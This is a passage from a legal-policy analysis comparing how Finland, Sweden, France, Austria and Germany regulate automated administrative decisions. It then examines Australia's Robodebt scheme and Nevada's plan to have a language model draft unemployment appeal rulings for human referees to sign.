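The government presented its bill in September 2022, and the committee gave its opinion in January 2023 (Hirvonen 2023). According to Finnish Customs, the law took effect on 1 May 2023, and authorities had until 31 October 2024 to make older systems comply.

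The KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) gives one of the clearest accounts of how the Finnish law works for an agency that has to apply it. It is the formal decision by which the agency, which supports Finland's employment offices, introduced software that issues statements about jobseekers. The bodies that pay unemployment benefit rely on these statements.

The agency first had to establish that the matter was suitable for automation. An authority may automate a matter that needs no case-by-case consideration, either because the outcome follows clearly from the law and the facts, or because the authority has a settled practice of always deciding cases with certain features the same way, even if the law leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The government's bill called cases of this second kind "type cases".

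The agency then needed rules, written in advance by a person, that covered which facts affect the result, how the software reaches it, when an official has to step in and which cases must be removed from automated processing. Learned systems cannot make the decision under this requirement, however accurate they are, because nobody wrote the patterns they use. The KEHA Centre therefore uses no "learning AI techniques". A Finnish office could not let Doyle's score of 70 percent decide his claim, even if such scores were right more often than its officials.

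It is less clear how the requirement applies when a language model drafts the software. Such a model can turn a benefits statute into a few hundred written rules, which an official can then read, correct and adopt. These should probably count as rules drawn up by a person if the official understands them, since anyone can inspect and test them just as if a colleague had written them. An official who adopts them unread would meet the wording of the requirement but defeat its purpose.

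Many cases need judgment on only one point. Finnish law allows an official to assess that point and software to finish the case. The registry office PRH says an officer verifies and approves in advance whatever needs case-by-case consideration. In Doyle's case, an official would decide whether his injury keeps him from suitable work, and the software would check his contributions, look up the weekly sum and send the letter. A case that doesn't meet the conditions for automation goes to a person, as the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains. The KEHA Centre also sends a case to a person whenever the jobseeker chooses to give a statement after getting a chance to be heard.

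An authority may automate a decision about an individual only if that person can challenge the whole decision and seek a correction from the same authority, or from another that shares responsibility for the data. The authority needn't offer this if it grants what the person asked for and nobody else is affected.

Jobseekers can't appeal against the employment statement itself. They can ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or wait for the benefit payer to make a decision based on it and appeal against that decision. For someone without wages, being able to get a quick answer from the employment authority matters more than the appeal.

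The last set of duties addresses the committee's question about responsibility. The authority must document the rules, test the system, monitor its results and appoint people to deal with errors. It must publish a formal decision to start using the system, and tell each person that software decided their case. For at least five years after a case closes, it must be able to show which rules the software applied and where an official took part. The KEHA Centre's decision names the head of unit who presented it and the director who approved it. These officials don't know the individual jobseekers, but a jobseeker who thinks the rules are unlawful can see who adopted them.

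### Sweden and France draw the line elsewhere

Sweden adopted few of these restrictions. Its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, provides that one official may make a decision alone, several may make it together, or an authority may make it automatically. The act treats automation as another way to organise an authority's work, and does not exclude discretionary decisions or machine-learning systems. Authorities must still hear people and give reasons under the act's ordinary rules, and other statutes and the GDPR impose their own limits.

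The Swedish approach lets an authority automate an easy decision without first checking whether some clause gives it discretion. But it also leaves the authority to decide for itself which discretionary decisions are easy, and an authority short of staff has a motive to classify many of them as easy.

In France, by contrast, the test is whether the authority controls the software. A group of senators challenged the French rules in 2018, and the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, upheld them on 12 June. It accepted that software could assess a person's situation if the authority had fixed the rules and criteria in advance. Because the authority must control the software and explain its results, the Council concluded that it may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.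 If the person asks the authority to reconsider a decision, it may not rely solely on the algorithm again.

The ban on self-revising algorithms might not cover a language model if the authority tested and approved each version. Developers usually keep a model fixed between releases, so it does not change its own rules from one claimant to the next. The authority would still have to explain the result, which is much harder. A language model can write Doyle a fluent page of reasons, but those reasons may not describe the process that produced the refusal.

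### The Spanish idea of a human reserve

The German and Finnish rules leave discretion to people but give little reason for doing so. Juli Ponce Solé, a professor of administrative law at the University of Barcelona, has tried to supply one in *Inteligencia artificial, Derecho administrativo y reserva de humanidad* (2019) and later work. He argues for reserving discretionary decisions for humans (a "human reserve"). Software could decide cases where the law leaves officials no choice, and could help officials with the others. Spain's law on public authorities allows automated action and requires each authority to name the body responsible for it, but does not exclude discretionary decisions.

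An official with discretion has a legal duty to weigh the interests at stake carefully. Ponce Solé thinks this requires empathy, because the official has to imagine what the outcome would mean for the people affected. A machine has no experience of unemployment or fear to help it do this.

This argument is strong in the case of the woman who lost her job. An official who has worried about money may notice that 120 euros is a week's food, and may ring her to ask about something missing from the form. But many discretionary decisions have little to do with anyone's feelings, such as those about a company's registration fee or the position of a bus stop. People also tend to feel more for those who resemble them, so empathy can make an official unfair to everyone else. The argument supports reserving decisions about hardship for people better than it supports reserving all discretionary decisions,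 and only if the officials have time to read what people send them.

Ponce Solé's other reason is that discretion needs abduction, which he argues machines cannot do. Abduction looks for the best explanation of something puzzling, whereas deduction applies a rule to a case and induction finds a pattern in many cases. An official uses deduction to conclude that Doyle passes the test because he paid contributions in five of the past ten years, and induction to estimate how often roofers with back injuries return to work. The official needs abduction to explain why Doyle's regular contributions stopped for three years and then resumed. He might have been in prison, working for cash, or abroad looking after his father.

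This no longer holds in 2026. Language models routinely do abductive tasks, such as working out why a program crashes or what might explain a contradiction in a file. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025) compared a model with doctors on 302 difficult published cases. The model's ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 59 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for doctors working without help. These results were first reported in 2023, so the model is several generations old. Models still propose wrong explanations, and a model can't find out about Doyle's father unless it can ask him, though an office can give it a way to do so.

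Even if machines were bad at abduction, that would not be a reason to limit automation to bound cases. Officials have to establish the facts in those cases too, which includes explaining things like the gap in Doyle's record. The discretionary decision on whether to backdate his payment may not require explaining anything puzzling.

A better reason to care about discretion doesn't depend on what machines can do. When a statute leaves a choice open, the legislature has decided that an authority should make it and answer for it. If a learned system makes that choice from patterns in old cases, nobody with the authority to choose may have chosen. This objection disappears if an accountable person has already settled the choice in a rule that the software applies. It therefore supports something closer to the Finnish law, with its type cases and written rules, than to section 35a.

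### Hard facts under fixed rules

Tax law has many bound questions that are as hard to answer as whether a job is "suitable" for Doyle. A violinist who practises at home and performs elsewhere can deduct the full cost of her study only if it is the centre of her professional work. The tax office must apply that test and has no discretion, yet two inspectors might disagree about whether a violinist who also teaches meets it. Even a simple calculation can do great harm if an authority uses the wrong facts, as Australia's government did in Robodebt, its scheme for recovering welfare payments.

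Section 35a can produce odd results because it does not address how difficult the facts are or what kind of software is used. If a legal provision permitted it, a language model could apply a vague term to a complicated file, since a vague term alone gives the authority no discretion or margin of assessment. A three-line program could not waive a parking fee for everyone on basic welfare, even if officials had always granted such requests. Finnish law would exclude the language model but could accept the program, as a type case with written rules.

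The Finnish answers seem better because they keep software away from disputed facts that a person hasn't assessed but let it handle the easy requests. Their weakness is that they exclude all learned systems, even where a tested system made fewer mistakes than officials about a question such as Doyle's ability to work.

### Writing discretion out of the law

A legislature that wants to automate a discretionary decision can remove the discretion. Germany did this in 2024 with a fee under the EU's drone rules. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Verordnung zur Einführung automatisierter Verwaltungsakte im Anwendungsbereich der Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2019/947* (2024), an ordinance introducing automated decisions, replaced a range of 20 to 50 euros with a flat 50 euros. Companies and other legal persons lost nothing by the change, because the federal aviation office already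 charged them 50 euros under an internal scale, without weighing their cases individually.

Removing discretion does more harm where officials have been using it. In an invented example, a town receives 1,000 requests a year to waive its parking fee. Its officials grant all 250 that come from people on basic welfare. They read the other 750 and grant 150, because of illness, debt or a death in the family. If the town council changes the rule so that only people on basic welfare get a waiver, software can decide all 1,000 requests, but 150 people who would have received a waiver will have to pay.

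Under the Finnish approach, the town could treat the welfare recipients as a type case. Software would grant their 250 requests and officials would read the other 750. This would probably save less than a quarter of the work, because these requests were the quick ones, but nobody would lose a waiver.

The council might reasonably prefer the flat rule, which is cheaper and more predictable and doesn't favour residents who write more moving letters. But adopting it means refusing 150 people, and the council should make that decision openly, knowing the figure. If councillors approve the change as a technical step towards automation, they may not notice that they have made a decision about hardship.

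### Austria's 2026 law and Germany's plans

Austria has gone further than Germany. Until 2026, a person had to approve every formal decision by an Austrian authority. The lower house of parliament voted on 23 September 2026 to allow fully automated decisions, as APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports. The upper house approved the law on 8 October, with the opposition parties voting against it, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

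Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that the Austrian law permits both rule-based systems and AI, and has no equivalent of Germany's rule against automating discretionary decisions. According to the government's explanatory notes, discretion and vague legal terms do not in themselves rule out automation, for example if the administration has issued a decree on how officials are to use their discretion. A ministry decides by ordinance which matters software may handle, and if it hasn't, the authority itself may decide. German authorities also need a legal provision, but the exclusion of discretionary decisions limits what an ordinance there can allow.

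Instead of that exclusion, the authority must keep a "determining influence" over the process. It must be able to trace how the system works, test it before use, stop a case and pass it to a person, and check results while the system runs. According to the notes, officials are expected to check samples rather than every decision. The notes also indicate that authorities will usually have to rule out systems that keep learning in use, but this is not in the statute. Each automated decision must carry a label.

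| Country | Can software alone make a discretionary decision? | Can a learned system decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | No | The section doesn't distinguish |
| Finland | Only in type cases, or after an official has assessed the point that needs judgment | No |
| Sweden | The general law sets no limit | The general law sets no limit |
| France | Yes, under criteria fixed in advance | Not if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control |
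| Austria | Yes, for example where a decree settles how to use the discretion | Yes, if the authority keeps a determining influence |

Under the Austrian law, a person can object to an automated decision within two weeks without giving a reason. The decision then lapses, and a human official has to make a new one. This is close to the right to ask for a human official that seemed preferable to a ban in the Swiss debate, except that it comes after the decision. It has some of the same weaknesses. Someone in hospital can easily miss the deadline. And if the whole decision lapses, a claimant who received part of what she asked for would seem to risk losing that part while she waits. The right to object does not extend to automated penalty orders, where the older remedies still apply.

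An authority can also cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months, for instance after discovering an error that affected thousands of people. Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of parliament, objected that this undermines legal certainty. He is right about people who have already spent a grant, but the power can also help people whom the software wrongly refused. Letting the authority correct decisions only in the person's favour would have met his objection.

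The law lets AI handle cases independently once a ministry or authority has issued the ordinance, but its supporters described something more modest. Wolfgang Gerstl of the conservative People's Party told parliament that no decision would simply be left to an AI, and Muna Duzdar, a Social Democrat, said the aim was not to have AI handle cases independently. Veit Dengler, an independent, complained that the law doesn't separate ordinary automation from generative AI. *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, an open letter from the digital rights group epicenter.works, makes the same criticism, though it accepts automated decisions for low-risk mass procedures with clear rules. Finland's law makes the distinction between ordinary automation and generative AI in a few words.

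Germany may follow. The federal government's reform programme, the *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (2025), promises to amend the Administrative Procedure Act to make AI easier to use, including by adding a legal basis for fully automated decisions. It also promises to cut federal staff by 8 percent and to write new laws so that they allow automation. If drafters do so, new German statutes will give officials less discretion, and section 35a will exclude fewer decisions from automation even if no one amends it.

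The section itself has not changed so far. On 21 May 2026 the Bundestag amended other parts of the act through the *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026). It based its vote on a committee report, the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), and the changes in that report deal with matters such as e-mail, electronic evidence and deadlines for permits.

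### Advice that an official signs

The German and Finnish rules apply only when no person approves the decision. If an official signs it, neither section 35a nor the Finnish requirement that people write the rules applies, even if a learned system recommended the outcome and wrote the reasons. A town could therefore have a language model read the 750 difficult waiver requests and draft refusals for 600 of them, as long as an official approved each refusal.

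This gives authorities a perverse incentive. A simple program that grants waivers to welfare recipients needs a legal basis in Germany, or documentation, testing and a published decision in Finland. A far more opaque system that drafts refusals for an official to sign is not subject to those rules. The GDPR might apply if the official nearly always follows the draft, as the SCHUFA judgment suggests, but someone would first have to find out whether the official does.

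Much of the German government's planned use of AI is of this kind. Its reform programme includes AI that checks documents in visa applications and supports officials with complex assessments. A government bill described in the Bundestag's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) would expand the use of AI across the migration authorities. Visa and asylum cases involve disputed facts and sometimes discretion, so they are among the most natural decisions to reserve for humans. If officials sign what the system drafts, applicants will depend on whatever duties the law places on officials who act on a machine's advice.

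## Robodebt and the removal of human checks in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government told about 433,000 people that they had received too much in welfare benefits and had to pay some back. It had calculated these debts unlawfully. The scheme became known as Robodebt, but its software was a simple rule-based system that did little more than divide and subtract. People designed the scheme, approved it and defended it for years, so it is a good test of what a requirement for human decisions can prevent.

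### How a year's income became a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing for two weeks can receive the full payment for those weeks, however much she earns later in the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, relied on recipients to report their fortnightly income. The tax office had income figures from employers, but these figures covered the whole tax year or whatever period the employer stated.

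The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out the calculation:

1. The department took a person's employment income for the year from the tax office's records.
2. It divided this income evenly among the year's fortnights.
3. For each fortnight, it compared the average with the income that the person had reported.
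4. Where the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their income.
5. If the person failed to show this, it demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

An example with invented payment rates shows what could go wrong. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and the department takes off 50 cents for every dollar someone earns above $100. Nadia leaves university and spends the first 13 fortnights of the tax year looking for work. She earns nothing, correctly reports no income and receives $6,500 in benefits. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming, and has earned $26,000 by the end of the year.

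| Each fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's real earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | $0 |
| Her earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | $50 | No claim |
| Apparent overpayment | $450 | $0 |

Nadia owes nothing, but her apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights comes to $5,850. The department's 10 percent penalty brings the total to $6,435, almost everything she received.

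Averaging would have worked if Nadia had earned the same amount all year. It would also have worked if her employer had told the tax office when she started, but employers only had to give the tax year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

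Suppose that Nadia's brother earns $2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights, hides it while drawing the full benefit, and neither works nor claims for the rest of the year. He really owes $6,500. But his annual income is $26,000, so averaging gives him the same $5,850 debt as his honest sister. An annual total can be a good reason to look at someone's file, but it can't show which of these two people received too much.

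### The checks that disappeared

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), a mismatch used to be only the start of a review. Officers examined about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the size of the mismatch and the likelihood of an overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to provide more specific payment records. Officers sometimes used averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real earnings.

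Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's figure as sufficient unless the recipient disproved it. It expected most cases to run entirely online, with officials doing as little work as possible. It also went back about five years and planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. At the old rate, officers would have needed 43 years to review them.

Recipients now had to do the officers' job without the power to order employers to hand over pay records. A former waiter could only ask the restaurant for them, and some employers had gone out of business. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Its staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

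Many letters also went to old addresses. The department could use averaging to calculate a debt for someone who never received a letter, or for someone who logged on and truthfully confirmed her annual total. Nobody warned her how the department would use that total. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so Nadia would have had trouble finding out what she needed to disprove.

The department should have expected wrong debts. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. At that rate, about 60 percent of the full scheme's reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Nobody properly evaluated the pilot before the department went from a trial with around 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, contacting as many people in a week as it had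 previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

### What the government took and repaid

In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund what people had paid and cancel the remaining debts. Recipients also brought a class action, which has led to two settlements. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) gives the most recent totals.

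| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts the government unlawfully claimed | At least $1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money it recovered | About $751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, 2021 | About $112 million | Certain members of the class action |
| Further settlement, agreed in 2025 | $475 million, plus costs | Eligible members, including a new group |

The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the 2021 settlement mainly paid interest on money the government had wrongly held. The inquiry then uncovered evidence that supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government and the recipients signed a new settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026.

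The court did not try the misfeasance claim, but Justice Beach wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, "it certainly became clear by 2017". The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt debts. The new group in the settlement is people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

In its 2015 budget, the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from Robodebt. Instead, it had to return the money it collected through averaging and agree to pay about $600 million more in the two settlements. That figure includes legal costs but not the cost of administering the second settlement.

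### Five years of legal warnings

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with a law that based payments on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that officials should develop the scheme and work on the legal change.

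Eleven days later, a draft Cabinet proposal stated that the scheme needed no legislation. It left out averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

Warnings from inside and outside the government continued after the scheme started. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* collects several of them.

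| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks told a conference that averaging was unlawful | A department lawyer sent a summary to its head, and averaging continued |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that the law did not permit averaging | Officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it |
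| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors found no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | The department recalculated that person's debt as zero, but sought further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged figures alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on them alone in November |

A recipient named Masterton brought the March 2019 case. The department hoped to find other evidence that Masterton owed nothing and so end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. In November 2019 the government settled a case brought by a second recipient, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

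The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could have stopped the scheme in 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new in-house opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, Social Services officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely said that Human Services had since changed its process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman examined the scheme's written rules and concluded in April that they accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited this conclusion against their critics.

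The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission found that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because criminal courts could not use key admissions witnesses had made to it.

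### Which failure a human decision would have cured

According to Australian Public Law's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025), Yee-Fui Ng's book *Combatting the Code* treats Robodebt as an example of a poorly designed and implemented automated system. The website fits this description because it sometimes counted the same earnings twice, but better software would still have applied the unlawful rule, and done so more reliably.

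A law requiring a person to make the final decision might not have helped much either. In 2015, the department ran a manual version of the scheme, and staff still used the employer's figure to raise a debt when someone didn't respond. A whistleblower later said staff could not check the automated results against evidence recipients or employers had already provided. An official who signed Nadia's debt under those instructions would have demanded the same $5,850.

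The old reviews protected people because officers looked for evidence of what someone had earned in each fortnight. That standard of proof mattered more than whether a person or a machine applied it. If the law had required an official to find such evidence before raising a debt, Nadia would have been safe, since her employer's records would have shown that she started work halfway through the year. Software could also have protected her if the department had programmed it to ask employers for fortnightly figures and to close the case when none arrived.

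Requiring officials to investigate each case would still have limited the damage. Even if the department had told its officers to use averaging, they could not have sent out 20,000 notices a week without many more staff. Hiring them would have reduced the expected savings and given Cabinet less reason to approve the scheme. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. But slowness is a crude safeguard, because it would equally delay a lawful scheme that paid people money they were owed.

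Some people who decided or reviewed Robodebt cases objected to its rule, but the department kept using it. Managers ignored the staff who objected. Recipients could also appeal to the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those recipients' cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily learn that they had the same argument.

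These reviewers had everything that meaningful human involvement requires, including the authority to reach a different result. But they could correct only one debt at a time, while the department was producing thousands. When an authority applies a bad rule, the remedy needs to reach everyone the rule was applied to, as the court's declaration and the later refunds did.

Requiring humans to make decisions would not have prevented the senior officials' conduct, because they themselves chose what to tell Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and they had direct access to the legal advice. Holding them accountable required other people to see that advice in time. If the 2014 opinion had reached Cabinet with the proposal, ministers would have had to either drop the scheme or change the law openly, which would have meant asking parliament to rewrite past entitlements.

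### Reform after the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them specifically about automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework that would give people a clear way to seek review, have departments explain their automation in plain language, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Neither would require a person to make each decision.

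Several other recommendations deal more directly with how Robodebt survived. Any proposal to Cabinet should state whether it needs a change in the law and include the legal advice on this. The tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions on welfare, and department heads should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. According to the anti-corruption commission, the government has implemented the recommendations about the budget process and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

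Progress on automated decisions has been slower. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia, the successor to Human Services. After a wider consultation on AI in September 2024, it asked the Attorney-General's Department to design a framework for automated decisions, according to a submission to that department's consultation. In July 2026, ministers announced the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which again promised to "develop a framework" for federal agencies. Three years after the inquiry, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions.

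For most of a year, an automated aged care tool decided how much support older people received at home, and officials could not override results they believed were wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). Some people lost support even as their health declined. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only of results that are "clearly incorrect". In November, *The robot decides* (Weisenberger, 2026) still criticised the unaccountable use of algorithms in aged care and disability support.

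The lack of a human check matters far more in aged care than it did in Robodebt. A tool can follow a lawful rule and suit most people but still give the wrong result for a woman whose dementia makes her forget to mention her falls. An official who has spoken to her daughter could correct the result, if the law allowed it. If officials could correct only clear errors, they could not act when they had good evidence that the woman needed more help but reasonable people could disagree about how much.

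Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would let officials override automated results in high-risk cases. She accepts that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent, and free officials for cases that need judgment. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that over 80 percent of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. The respondents were constituents who took part in her consultation, so the survey is weak evidence of what Australians in general think.

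The bill would also require agencies to assess the risks before automating, tell people about automated decisions and explain them. It would create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) on OPAX, a site that tracks legislation. The bill was still before parliament in late November.

Some of these provisions would have done little against Robodebt. The bill prohibits unlawful automation, but Robodebt was already unlawful. It also generally prevents agencies from automating discretionary judgments, but calculating a debt from a person's income involves no discretion, so this limit would not have excluded it. An audit by the Ombudsman might have failed, as the 2017 investigation did, unless officials had to hand over their legal advice. Explaining the calculation to recipients would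 have been more useful. Anyone who saw Nadia's $26,000 spread across a whole year, when she had worked for only six months, could have spotted the mistake.

People still need somewhere to challenge such a mistake. Janina Boughey (2026), an administrative lawyer at the University of New South Wales, writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, although many of the changes AI has brought to work seem overwhelmingly positive. A longer queue would make someone in Nadia's position wait longer to clear a debt she doesn't owe. When a tribunal finds an agency's rule unlawful, the agency should therefore have to either appeal or correct every affected case itself, including those of people who never complained.

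## Nevada's AI-drafted unemployment rulings

Nevada turned to language models because of a long queue of appeals. The state's employment agency plans to have a Google system draft its rulings on disputed unemployment benefits. A human appeals referee would then sign or revise each draft. Every case would get some attention from a person, unlike many Robodebt cases. But the state mainly wants the system to save time, and referees now spend some of that time thinking about the case.

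### From the hearing to a draft

When hotels and entertainment venues shut in 2020, Nevada's weekly unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The backlog of appeals grew to more than 40,000. The agency couldn't easily hire more referees to clear the backlog, because the job requires specialised knowledge of state and federal law. It began working with Google in September 2023, and state officials approved a contract in August 2024.

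Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* set out the plan soon afterwards:

1. The referee holds a hearing, at which the worker and the employer give evidence.
2. The system receives the transcript and the documents, and searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals.
3. It drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim.
4. If the referee agrees, they sign the ruling and issue it. If not, they revise it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

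Officials have most often quoted a cut from three hours to five minutes. The figure comes from Carl Stanfield, the agency's head of IT, in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, published in mid-2024. An employee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, and the AI took five minutes to produce one, not including the time for someone to check it.

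By March 2026, the agency's figures were more modest. Without AI, a ruling took from ten minutes to several hours, and checking the AI's work could add ten to thirty minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Complex appeals would still go much faster with AI, but simple ones might take longer than without it.

Accounts of whether referees were using the system conflict. In May 2025 Stanfield described it to Route Fifty as already in use. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's entry for a technology award, reported that the system had cut turnaround times by up to 75 percent. Yet in March 2026, after poor accuracy had delayed the launch, the agency still planned to start using it "in the coming weeks". Later that year Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, wrote in *Wrong answers,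 faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, that the agency had rolled it out. So referees were probably signing AI-drafted rulings by the end of 2026, but the evidence is thin. The AI can't have done much to clear the backlog, which had already fallen below 5,000 when Gizmodo reported on the plan.

Google's contract requires a 90 percent success rate, measured by the share of rulings that state workers judge correct. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and overlooked some documents. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, told The Nevada Independent that it had fixed both problems and wanted accuracy a bit above 90 percent. Claimants don't have to consent to the use of AI in their appeals.

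### Whether the referee still decides

Imagine a hotel cook named Ortega quit because the kitchen's extractor fan had not worked for weeks. She can get benefits if she gave her employer a fair chance to repair the fan. Her manager says she never complained. Ortega says she complained twice, and she has submitted a text message she sent to her supervisor.

A referee who has watched both sides answer questions is better able to check the system's draft than most people who check a machine's work. If the referee leaves the hearing believing Ortega, and the system only writes up that conclusion in four pages with the right citations, the referee has decided the case.

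But the draft already contains a conclusion. Suppose the system overlooks the text message and drafts a finding that Ortega never complained. The referee, who may have held several other hearings since, has to notice the omission in a fluent and well-organised ruling. On Bygrave's reading, a referee who skims this draft and signs it has issued an automated decision.

Relevant law missing from a draft is just as hard to notice. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested AI research tools on state unemployment statutes. Asked which states help unemployed people start a business while keeping their benefits, Lexis+ AI, a commercial product, identified only six of the ten states in the original answer key. A referee can look up a wrong citation in a minute, but would have to know the law already to see that a provision was missing. Stanfield told Route Fifty that the AI will find law that referees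 may never have seen. That is useful when the system finds the right provision, but those referees would struggle to notice when it doesn't.

The referee may also be the last person who can correct the facts. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a court hearing a further appeal can't substitute its judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the referee signs a ruling that Ortega never complained, a judge who doubts it may have to leave it in place.

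### Minutes, cases and mistakes

Morgan Shah, also of Nevada Legal Services, argued that the state will get the savings it wants only if the review is cursory. Some invented figures can test this. A referee works eight hours a day, each hearing takes an hour, and one draft in ten is wrong. The longer the referee spends on a draft, the more of the wrong ones they catch. The number of mistakes that reach claimants is then:

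wrong rulings issued = drafts × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

With thirty minutes of review, for example, 1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.60) = 40.

| Referee's time on each ruling | Cases a day | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong rulings per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours, without a draft | 2.0 | Not applicable | 65 |
| 30 minutes | 5.3 | 60% | 40 |
| 10 minutes | 6.9 | 30% | 70 |
| 5 minutes | 7.4 | 10% | 90 |

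In this example, most of the time saved comes from not having to write the ruling from scratch. Cutting the review from thirty minutes to five adds only two cases a day, because each hearing still takes an hour, but it more than doubles the number of wrong rulings. So Shah's worry applies to the time saved by shortening the review, which the agency could give up and still decide nearly as many cases.

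The formula doesn't count the correct drafts that a referee changes to wrong rulings. If that happens to 2 percent of correct drafts, it adds 18 wrong rulings per 1,000. The total with a thirty-minute review is then 58 per 1,000, which is still fewer than the referee makes alone.

As the system improves, review can start to add more mistakes than it removes. If only 2 percent of drafts are wrong, 1,000 drafts contain 20 mistakes. A referee who catches 60 percent of them corrects 12 and misses 8. If the same referee still spoils 2 percent of the correct drafts, that adds about 20 new mistakes, so about 28 wrong rulings are issued, compared with 20 without review. Mistakes also become harder to catch when they are rare. A referee who decides five cases a day would see a wrong draft about once every two weeks, and might reasonably stop expecting one.

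### What happens when people check machines

Laws around the world rely on people being able to do this checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, official guidance and documents about two kinds of risk score. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

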